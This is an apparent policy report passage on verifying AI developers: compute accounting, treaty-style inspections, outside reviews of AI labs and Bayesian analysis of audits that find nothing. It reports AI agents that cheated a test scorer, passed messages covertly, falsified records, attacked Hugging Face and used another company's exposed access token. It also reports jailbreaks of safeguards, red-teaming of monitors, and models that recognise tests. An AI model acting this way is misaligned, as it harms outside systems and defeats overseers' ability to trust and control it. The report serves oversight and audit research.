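Under this scheme a company would declare the large computing clusters it owns and what it used them for, including the trained models, data and code. The models, data and code are its most valuable secrets, so the checks would run on secured computers that release little more than a verdict. An inspector would need to check a full inventory of the company's chips and a log of all the work done on them, but none of the laws described earlier requires either.

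Chips are the part of AI development that inspectors can count. Inspectors could check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips at any point from manufacture to destruction. The supply chain makes this easier, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. A worldwide count would still start with large gaps. According to figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners but identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so inspectors with access to sales records could probably do better.

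Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. As developers learn to train capable models with less computing power, a serious violation could take place in an ordinary-looking building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of an inspection system. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) identifies the same gap but adds that violators would prefer to use monitored clusters, because most of the computing power is there. If so, inspecting declared sites would still catch some cheating, or at least force it onto a smaller scale.

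### Selection, monitoring and visits

Random selection transfers well to AI because training is a long series of similar steps, and inspectors can check a random sample of them. *SciCheck* (2026), a protocol for confirming that scientists carried out the training they report, works this way. Inspectors could also select chips at random. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes short-notice requests to return particular chips. A buyer who had secretly resold those chips would struggle to comply. The paper classes this method as novel and on-site inspection as established but invasive.

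Power meters and recorders on network cables would be the counterparts of the IAEA's cameras and seals for continuous monitoring. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a cluster and the outside world, so that inspectors would not need a device on every chip. The recordings would be raw evidence of how the company used the cluster, and someone would still have to work out whether that use was allowed. An undeclared cluster would have no recorder. Devices closer to the chips would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues estimate that precise coverage could take millions of them. The chips could also keep their own records using built-in security features, but researchers have repeatedly broken such features, and replacing insecure chips would be very expensive.

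Site visits need no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them "currently deployable", although they take a lot of labour and leave sites unmonitored between visits. Their main weakness is that a chip looks the same whether it is running a model for customers or training a secret one. The American inspectors at Votkinsk could recognise a banned missile by measuring it and looking inside its canister. Inspectors in a data centre can confirm that the declared chips are there, but they need records to find out what the chips have been used for.

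Article 92 of the EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission a limited challenge right, the power to evaluate a model. The Commission needs a reason to suspect something, but it doesn't have to accuse another government, as a country demanding a chemical challenge inspection would. Employees could supply that reason. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send staff to an office that the inspectors control. If every visit lasts equally long, the company can't tell who reported a violation.

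### Compute accounting

Compute accounting is the nearest thing in AI to the IAEA's material accounting. Auditors estimate how much computing the company's chips did over a period and subtract what the declared uses would have needed:

unexplained computing = computing done on declared chips − computing needed for verified, declared uses

If the computing left unaccounted for is too small for a large training run, the company can't have carried out an undeclared one on those chips. But inspectors can't recover missing records of computing the way they can measure nuclear material again after the seals on a store fail. Computing leaves nothing behind to measure, so if a data centre's meters fail for a month, counting the chips won't show what they did in that time.

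Even with working meters, both terms on the right are uncertain. The share of a chip's theoretical capacity that goes into useful work ranges from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the job and the quality of the software. Chips also repeat some calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a company that declares a run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The company might be honest despite the mismatch.

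Baker and colleagues describe three ways to handle this uncertainty:

- Auditors count the hours for which the chips were active and assume that the declared jobs ran about as efficiently as possible. Any hours left over need an explanation.
- Auditors estimate the number of operations from the chips' power consumption and limit how many repeated calculations the company may claim.
- Auditors compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern that the declared job should produce. A company might defeat this check by finding a way to finish the job in fewer chip-hours while imitating the expected pattern.

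None of these methods is ready to use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated the feasibility of compute accounting as medium and estimated that it would need less than a year. Baker and colleagues, writing in the same year, listed suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and reliable estimates of efficiency among the unsolved problems.

Compute accounting also can't show how a model behaves. Two training runs of the same size can produce a harmless model and one that helps with cyberattacks, and their accounts would be identical. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on computing may fail to achieve its policy goal. Accounting could also miss small jobs. Stripping the safeguards from a finished model takes far less computing than training it did, so it could fall within the margin of error. But accounting can make evaluations more trustworthy.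 If auditors know which models a company has trained, the company can't easily submit a safe one for testing and hide another.

### A routine inspection of a declared training run

An imaginary inspection, with invented figures, shows how these methods might fit together. A developer declares 50,000 chips in one data centre, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. It also declares a 100-day training run of 1.44 × 10^26 operations, which is above the Illinois threshold, and hands over the code and data through a secured computer. It lists the cluster's other planned work for those 100 days.

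During training, the company divides the run into 10,000 segments and saves the model's state at the start and end of each. At regular intervals it sends the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of these records, so it can't change them later without being noticed. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a way to link these records in a chain from the starting state to the finished model. If the chain is unbroken, inspectors can check that the model the company presents came from the run it declared.

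During a visit, the inspectors compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the declaration and look for tampering on the power meters. They also draw 50 of the 10,000 segments. As in *SciCheck*, the draw uses a random number generated after the company sent its fingerprints, so the company could not have known which segments to prepare. The inspectors load the saved starting state of each drawn segment, repeat the training steps with the declared data, and compare the result with the saved end state. The two will rarely match exactly, because tiny rounding errors depend on the order in which chips add numbers. The inspectors therefore check whether the difference is small compared with how much the model changed during the segment.

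Re-running half a per cent of the training would take 1,000 chips about 17 days. If the company had faked 5 per cent of the segments and every fake failed the test, the inspectors would have a 92 per cent chance of drawing at least one fake. But if it had put forbidden data into a single segment, they would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of drawing that segment. Baker and colleagues also warn that a company might construct segments that pass the test without doing the training, so inspectors would need further checks to detect these forgeries.

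To balance the accounts, the inspectors then assume that the declared run used 50 per cent of the chips' theoretical capacity, a level that training runs commonly reach.

| Item | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Active time recorded by the meters | 120 |
| Declared training run, at 50 per cent efficiency | 80 |
| Other verified uses | 28 |
| Unexplained | 12 |

The unexplained 12 million chip-hours would be enough for a secret training run of about 2 × 10^25 operations. But an honest company would show the same gap if its declared run had reached only 43 per cent efficiency. Inspectors can't distinguish these cases using only the totals, a problem that nuclear inspectors also face at large plutonium plants. The AI inspectors would ask the company to explain the gap, and if the answer did not satisfy them, they could re-run more segments or ask for more intrusive monitoring.

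If the company's logs confirm the lower efficiency, the inspectors can report that the segments they sampled matched the declaration and that they found no sign of an undeclared training run on this cluster. They should also state the assumptions about efficiency and the largest run they could have missed. They cannot claim that the company trained no other model, because it may have chips elsewhere, or that the model is safe, because the inspection did not test what it can do.

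### The Uppsala studies

Two studies from Uppsala University in Sweden apply data on past treaties to the design of an AI inspection system. Both are short, exploratory pieces from a two-day research sprint in April 2026, where about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students worked with the university's treaty database.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties dating from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases, and an institution supplied the inspectors in 4.9 per cent. In treaties with more members, an institution supplied them in 47.4 per cent. This is probably because two countries can organise mutual visits, but a hundred would struggle to. Findings from neutral staff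 are also harder to dismiss as political. Institutions used remote monitoring, such as always-on cameras, eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other.

Reclassifying one or two cases would change these ratios considerably, because there are only 99 mechanisms in total and 4.9 per cent of the bilateral ones is at most four. The data also describe what treaties provide for, so an unused provision counts as much as one that led to thousands of visits.

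Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international body with three layers of inspection. The first is a global monitoring network that collects data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with any data companies volunteer. The second is on-site inspections, either routine visits to the largest facilities or visits in response to anomalies and government requests. The third is a challenge inspection that starts automatically when the network detects a large enough anomaly in computing, so no government has to make an accusation.

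The automatic trigger is the most useful idea in the design, because no government has ever demanded a chemical challenge inspection. But it would be hard to calibrate. In the imaginary inspection above, ordinary inefficiency looked like a secret training run. A trigger sensitive enough to catch smaller runs would also send inspectors after many gaps caused by inefficiency. The proposal leaves this problem to later work.

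The other study, *Trust but Quantify* by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. The score combines six features, with the most weight on the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. The original START treaty scored highest, at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Treaties on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than those on low-risk weapons, with many exceptions that the researchers attribute to the politics of each negotiation. They expect AI agreements to rely on reporting and on checks that start when a model reaches some threshold, because deep access to systems and training data would be much harder to obtain.

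Such a score measures how ambitious a treaty is on paper. New START ranked second although its inspections stopped in 2020, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored nearly 19 points without any inspections. The scores are weak evidence of how likely violations are to be detected, so they can't support the study's further claim that deep access and automatic triggers make verification most effective.

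### How far the comparison holds

The fullest argument for borrowing from nuclear inspections is Baker's 2023 study, which he did mainly as a contractor for OpenAI. He considered only the training of models on large numbers of specialised chips. He expected companies and governments to object to inspections because of secrecy, cost, and the lack of legal authority and precedent. He argued that nuclear inspectors had overcome similar objections. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were, and countries with secret centrifuge designs let the IAEA install cameras near the centrifuges. The first nuclear safeguards covered only research reactors and similar facilities, and governments extended them as they gained experience.

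Baker's optimism depends on developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on building an early, incomplete inspection system that governments can expand. The checking methods don't exist yet. Audits under the Illinois act could provide some of the inspection system, although the act doesn't require auditors to count chips.

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, reached a similar conclusion from five international arrangements. Their strongest evidence is the failure of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff while belonging to it, and other countries learned the programme's extent only from defectors, the first of whom left in 1989. Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement will need strong verification. But they also describe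 how Iran hid a nuclear programme from inspectors until an opposition group publicly exposed it in 2002. Both cases support protecting people who come forward as much as they support inspections.

Nuclear and chemical inspectors already deal with materials whose purpose depends on the user. Enriched uranium also fuels power stations, and most chemical inspections take place at ordinary factories. This weakens the critics' objection that AI chips are different because they have many legitimate uses. Andersson Sundén and colleagues draw too sharp a contrast between sarin, which has no civilian use, and AI chips, which can train both medical models and cyberweapons in the same cluster.

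A bigger difference is that nuclear and chemical inspectors can often settle the matter with a measurement. They can weigh plutonium or find particles of enriched uranium on a cloth, but a training run leaves no such physical trace. The question that matters most to the public is whether a model is dangerous, which is a judgement about its capabilities, and treaty inspection offers no method for making it. Baker and colleagues partly address this by having inspectors establish which model the company trained and how, and evaluators then test it. This brings the inspectors' work closer to treaty inspection, but leaves the hard judgement to evaluations, which Baker and colleagues describe as limited.

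AI also changes faster than weapons do. The chemical weapons inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work, but AI capabilities change substantially within 6 to 24 months. According to Baker's history, the IAEA could adopt new inspection technology by majority vote, while changes that national legislatures had to approve took years longer. An AI law could therefore establish the auditors' right of access and let a technical body update the methods. Companies or governments could use the same flexibility to weaken the inspections, a risk that also worried nuclear negotiators.

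Inspectors would also be hard to recruit, because AI companies pay qualified people several times what international inspectorates do. The OPCW makes its own shortage worse by limiting staff to seven years of service. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI inspectorate could attract experts by offering them inspiring work beyond policing, which might help a little. Automated meters and re-runs would reduce the number of inspectors needed, but people would still have to investigate discrepancies and interpret evaluations.

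Finally, treaties bind countries, while the audits now planned in the United States examine companies. Private firms are familiar with inspectors, since they own many of the plants that the IAEA and the OPCW visit, but in those cases the government has accepted the inspections and must answer for violations. A company should be easier to catch than a country, because it has no army or seat on an international council, and its own government can search its offices, question its staff and get records of its chip purchases from suppliers. But a private auditor lacks those state powers and has only the access that a law or contract provides. Treaty inspectors also don't depend on the inspected factory for their next contract, whereas under both the Accord and the Illinois act, the company hires its own auditor.

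## What have outside reviews of AI developers found so far?

In 2025 and 2026, several outside organisations reviewed AI developers with only the access each company granted. They reported more problems than the chemical weapons inspectors, who recorded no unresolved doubts about compliance in 2024. Reviewers who checked a company's argument that its models were safe mostly accepted the conclusion but criticised the evidence. Those who tried to get past a company's safeguards succeeded. In the summer of 2026, developers disclosed that their models had attacked real computer systems during tests, which makes it possible to compare the earlier reviews with later events.

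Some of the reviews described here examined one written argument, others evaluated a single model, and none audited a whole company.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its 2025 pilot report dealt with sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model corrupting safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low.

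METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the outside check on this argument. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worked on it for ten weeks. Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft of an internal critique, sample data from its own tests and written answers to a list of assumptions that METR wanted it to confirm. To check those answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but listed three significant and nine minor objections, down from six significant and 17 minor ones in an earlier draft.

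Although the review ended in agreement, a follow-up question from METR led Anthropic to correct a claim that METR considered important to the safety argument. Developers can look for signs of bad intent in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out, which makes the chain of thought less useful as a warning. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on these models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

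In February 2026 Anthropic produced a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR spent three weeks reviewing it. Anthropic again shared the unredacted text and an internal critique, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but its objections were more serious than before. It suspected that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, had made Anthropic's results look better than they should. It was also uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from its testers.

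METR also found little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. But three had first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and then counted them all as "no".

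Anthropic used the same survey as its main evidence in another part of its February report, where it argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* took seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April. This time METR saw the survey questions. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50 per cent", so the answers could not distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 49 per cent chance. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had crossed a risk threshold.

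METR agreed that the risk was very low but considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible public reports that anyone had used the model to automate a risky field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

METR wrote two versions of this review. The original assesses Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April, and the updated version allows for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make in response. The main difference concerns the survey. Anthropic had counted one of the five employees it contacted as a "no", although that person had never directly answered the question. METR listed this as a significant issue in the original and removed it from the update. In its summary, METR recommends the original because it covers the report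 as METR first received it.

Anthropic's revisions had also removed two significant and six minor objections from the sabotage review, and there too METR (2026) pointed readers to the earlier version. Someone who read only the updated versions would think METR had found less than it did. If auditors publish only their final reports, after the company has fixed what it can, the public record will understate what the audits achieve.

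These reviews came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6. METR published the sabotage review on 12 March, weeks after the model's public release, and the other on 8 May, three months after the release. Anthropic published its next risk report in mid-August. According to METR's list of publications, METR reviewed two sections of that report, on misalignment and on automated research, and published the results in October and November.

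The August report was less reassuring than the February one. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter, and this worsened its assessment of risks from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. METR had not reviewed the chemical and biological sections of the February report, so its agreement with Anthropic on sabotage and automated research gave no assurance about this filter.

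### Clean tests and a missing verdict

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested four models directly for sabotage (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5 were each given a simulated job as a research assistant inside an AI company, with chances to do safety research badly on purpose. The testers found no case in which a model did so. An automatic grader flagged some transcripts, but people who read a sample of those judged every one to be a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused the work outright, which isn't sabotage because the user knows about it.

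The testers could read the full chain of thought of the three Anthropic models but not of GPT-5, so the GPT-5 result depends more on the model's visible behavior. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident of escaping detection.

The results are also harder to interpret because the models sometimes recognised that they might be in a test. With reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned this possibility in 36.3 per cent of cases and the early Opus 4.5 in 17.1 per cent. The models could barely tell the simulation from real use on ordinary programming tasks, but they identified the sabotage scenarios as tests more often, so the simulation was least convincing in the situations the study was about.

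Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* lists its assessments in 13 entries from February 2025 to July 2026. By a rough count, seven report something worrying, such as deception, deliberate underperformance or a strong ability to recognise tests, and five are reassuring. The remaining entry, for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, states only that Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment".

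The entry gives no reason. Evaluation awareness is a plausible one, though this is a guess. Apollo Research had found strong evidence of it in Claude Sonnet 4.5 about four months earlier, and good behaviour in a test may not carry over to normal use if the model detects the test.

Whatever the reason, an evaluator who gives no verdict on a model has supplied no evidence about it either way. Finding no problems is different, because the evaluator has run tests that could have gone badly, so the result is some evidence in the model's favour, even if it is weak. The IAEA likewise states that it cannot draw a conclusion for 15 countries with outdated agreements, instead of listing them with the countries where it found no problem. For Opus 4.6, METR agreed that sabotage was unlikely and Apollo gave no verdict, so only METR's review is a clean result.

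### Tests of safeguards and monitoring

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from getting help with cyberattacks. In six hours of work, its experts developed a universal jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards that works across many kinds of request. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the public had only OpenAI's word that the released version was safe.

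OpenAI said that other outside testers it had engaged confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. This shows that the known jailbreaks no longer worked, but not that another six hours of expert work would have failed to find a new one. AISI's test produced a finding about an earlier configuration, but not about the one that customers received.

Apollo Research also assessed GPT-5.5 and found no evidence that its risk of catastrophic scheming was substantially higher than that of the comparison models. Both results could be right, because Apollo tested what the model might do on its own, while AISI tested what a hostile user could make it do.

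METR has also tested the systems that companies use to monitor their internal AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, where one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, also found several new vulnerabilities.

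These three tests all found weaknesses, while METR's reviews of written arguments all ended in agreement. This doesn't make the safeguard tests better audits, because the two kinds of review ask different questions. Experts looking for a way past a defence will usually find one, but they will usually also conclude that a current model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The share of reviews with clean results therefore depends heavily on which questions companies ask outsiders to answer, and can't be used to measure how safe the companies are.

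### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist investigate. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI.

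The resulting report, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, answers seven agreed questions:

1. Which models took part? About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5 per cent were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available.
2. What instructions did they have? They had to complete hacking tasks using one specified weakness in each target.
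3. What did they do, and in what order? They built up a shared effort to cheat on the test, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of it.
4. What was their reasoning? They mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was out of bounds and joined in anyway.
5. Did they try to conceal their actions? Some did. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified records, all of them small-scale, and the reasoning that the investigators saw was about fooling the scorer, not people.
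6. Did they work together? Yes, extensively. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files.
7. Did the test itself contribute? Yes, because many of its tasks were impossible to solve as instructed, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

Wijk and colleagues had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice. In total they spent six days on site, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and spoke with nine researchers. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196 from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. They substantially expanded and revised their report after each return visit, so a report based on the two planned days would have contained considerably less.

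Even so, the reviewers could not query the internal model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. There was also far too much material for them to read, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

The agreement also left out important subjects: how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, although it has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. METR accepts that an investigation covering root causes could take weeks or months, as The Decoder reported, and that narrower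 ones can establish the basic facts sooner.

OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The outside investigators had not seen or checked that account. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text. The noted redactions included some context on how OpenAI had trained and used the internal model. In a letter of 9 September, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the investigators' access to any information.

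This investigation is good evidence that outsiders can establish a lot in six days when a company cooperates. Unlike the other reviews, though, it began with a known attack, so it provides no evidence about whether a routine audit would have discovered the attack or the conditions that led to it.

### Did earlier reviews cover the summer's incidents?

Besides the attack on Hugging Face, other incidents that summer happened during tests run by outsiders. OpenAI (2026) described two cases. In late July, AISI was testing models' hacking skills with internet access deliberately enabled and some safeguards disabled. It identified 19 events in which models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and in one of these the model used an access token that another company's agent had left exposed. AISI noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test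 began and contained the activity within about an hour.

The other case involved Irregular, a security firm that tests models for OpenAI. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. In one exercise, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into that site.

The table compares these events and the Hugging Face attack with the subjects of the earlier reviews.

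| Earlier review | Answer | Did it cover what went wrong in July? |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Risk very low | No. It concerned older models from another company |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Risk very low but not negligible | Partly. It considered agents acting without permission, but only at Anthropic |
| Anthropic's monitoring of agents, March 2026 | Several new vulnerabilities | Partly. Monitoring was relevant, but this was Anthropic's |
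| Sabotage of safety research by four models | No case found | No. It did not test attacks on outside systems |
| Safeguards of GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Universal jailbreak found | No. It concerned misuse by people |
| Automated research with Claude Opus 4.6, May 2026 | Risk very low, but evidence inadequate | No |
| Scheming by GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | No evidence of substantially higher risk than in comparison models | Partly. It covered one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, but not the internal one |

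None of these reviews covered the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack or the test environments that AISI and Irregular ran. METR had warned of this gap in general terms in January 2025, arguing that models can be dangerous before public release and that testing them just before release is not enough.

The kinds of behaviour were less surprising. In its review of Opus 4.6, METR had listed over-eager actions, a tendency to acquire access keys, and cheating in more than 10 per cent of runs on one set of long programming tasks. It considered such behaviour low in severity but inferred that similar problems might have escaped detection. In July OpenAI's agents cheated on a far larger scale, and GPT-5.6 Sol used someone else's access token. METR had reviewed a different company's model, so its findings were not a prediction of these events, but they were an early sign of a problem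 shared by more than one developer.

METR was more reassuring about whether a company would notice agents passing messages to each other. It accepted Anthropic's argument that if information connected with misalignment spread to hundreds of copies of its model over a few days, at least one human operator would probably come across it. METR accepted this for use inside the company, but not for use by customers. At OpenAI, more than a thousand agents exchanged messages on message boards for days, after others had used similar boards in training since May. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's argument assumed its own safeguards and people working alongside the agents, while OpenAI's agents were running in an automated test. Still, the events at OpenAI are a reason to test Anthropic's claim rather than accept it as plausible.

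Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol was no more likely than recent OpenAI models to cause a catastrophe by scheming. It dates this finding to 9 July, the day after the agents set up their message board. Comparing the model with other OpenAI models can miss a fault that they all share. An attack on another company to cheat on a test is serious, but it does not contradict a finding about catastrophic scheming.

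The incidents cast more doubt on treating a lack of public incidents as evidence of safety. METR had been more confident about Opus 4.6 because the public had used it for weeks without a major incident. Public use can reveal faults that many customers would notice, but it reveals little about what happens inside a company. Anyone who had judged OpenAI's internal agents in June by the lack of public reports would have missed the message boards. Blumenthal also cites a magazine report in which an OpenAI employee said that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The quotation is second-hand and concerns one company, but it also suggests that internal incidents can go unreported publicly.

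METR had already suggested ways to strengthen such evidence. In October 2025 it recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents and share the records with reviewers, so that a claim to have found nothing worrying would be more convincing. In March 2026 it recommended that the company extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming agent, from 10 per cent of use to nearly all use.

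## How much does an inspection that finds nothing show?

A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a problem had there been one. METR's advice that Anthropic record more incidents and monitor more of Claude Code's use follows from this general principle. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, makes the principle exact.

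### The calculation

Suppose that someone puts the probability that a company is committing a violation at p before any inspection. Each inspection has a detection probability d, so a violator passes one inspection with probability 1 − d. If every inspection gives a fresh chance of discovery, the violator passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − d)^n. For now, suppose also that a company with nothing to find always passes. A run of n clean results then has two possible explanations: a violator escaped every time, or there was no violation. The probability of a violation is the first explanation's share of the total:

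probability of a violation after n clean inspections = p(1 − d)^n / [p(1 − d)^n + 1 − p]

Suppose the probability of a violation before any inspection, p, is 0.1, and a company passes five inspections. If each inspection has a probability d = 0.3 of detecting a violation, a violator would pass all five with probability 0.7^5, or about 0.17, and the probability of a violation falls from 10 per cent to about 1.8 per cent. If d = 0.02, a violator would pass all five about nine times in ten, and the probability falls only to about 9.1 per cent, so the same clean record is almost no evidence of compliance. It would take about 88 of the weaker inspections to match five of the stronger ones, or about 88 years at one audit a year.

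The result also depends on the starting point, p. After five clean inspections with d = 0.3, someone who began 90 per cent confident that there was a violation should still be about 60 per cent confident. Auditors can't tell readers what p to start from, but they can estimate d for a particular kind of failure and publish it, so that readers can do the calculation from their own starting points.

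Real inspectors also raise false alarms. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, the IAEA's technical advisers listed the probability of a false alarm and the risk of detection among the terms that needed numerical values. Kelley (2023), who was an inspector in Iraq, recalls in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* several cases there in which samples contaminated at the IAEA gave false positives, which led to incorrect accusations against the Iraqis.

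False alarms make clean results less informative. If an honest company fails a share f of its inspections, each clean result multiplies the odds of a violation by (1 − d)/(1 − f) instead of 1 − d. With d = 0.3 and f = 0.1, five clean results leave a 3.1 per cent probability of a violation, instead of 1.8 per cent. If f equals d, a clean result is no evidence either way, because honest companies and violators pass equally often.

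### Blind spots

If every inspection has the same blind spot, repeating inspections cannot reveal the violations that fall within it. Suppose that half of all possible violations are of a kind the inspectors' method can never detect. These account for 5 percentage points of the original 10 per cent probability of a violation. However many inspections find nothing, the probability of a violation cannot fall below 0.05/(0.05 + 0.9), or about 5.3 per cent.

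Every column of the table starts from 10 per cent. In the last column, inspectors have a 60 per cent chance of catching each of half the possible violations and no chance of catching the rest, so their average chance is again 30 per cent.

| Clean inspections | 2% detection probability | 30% detection probability | 60% for half of violations, 0% for the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
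| 5 | 9.1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| 20 | 6.9% | Under 0.01% | 5.3% |

After one inspection, the last two columns agree. After five, the probability of a violation is almost three times as high with the blind spot as without it, and more inspections by the same method barely change it. One inspection by a different method, with a 30 per cent chance of catching the hidden kind of violation, would lower it to about 3.8 per cent.

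Uncertainty about d has a similar effect, because all the inspections may be weak for the same reason. A reader might think it equally likely that a company's audits all have a detection probability of 30 per cent or that they all have one of 2 per cent. After five clean results, this reader should still put the probability of a violation at about 5.6 per cent. The AI Assurance Levels don't include detection probabilities, so readers of audits based on them will face this kind of uncertainty.

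### Checking a sample

When inspectors check a random sample of declared items, they can calculate their chance of finding a bad one. Suppose that a company has 200 logs of safety tests and has falsified five of them. An auditor who checks n of the N logs at random leaves any particular log unchecked with probability 1 − n/N, and leaves all r bad ones unchecked with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^r. Setting this equal to β, the acceptable risk of missing them all, gives the sample size:

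n = N(1 − β^(1/r))

Suppose 5 of 200 logs are bad (r = 5, N = 200) and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of missing all of them (β = 0.05). The formula gives 90.1, so the auditor needs to check 91 logs. That is almost half of the logs, even though the auditor needs to find only one of the five bad ones.

The IAEA uses this formula to decide how many items to check. The formula is an approximation, and the exact answer in this example is 90. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, Krieger and Burr of the IAEA found that the exact calculation never needs a larger sample than the approximation in nuclear inspections, and saves at most three items.

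The choice of r matters much more. The IAEA sets it to the number of items a country would have to tamper with to obtain a significant quantity, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. If a store holds 200 containers with 1.6 kilograms of plutonium each, the country would need five. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, pointed out that the formula's assumption of equal weights is generally wrong to some extent. A country that chose the fullest containers would need fewer of them, so it would be harder to catch.

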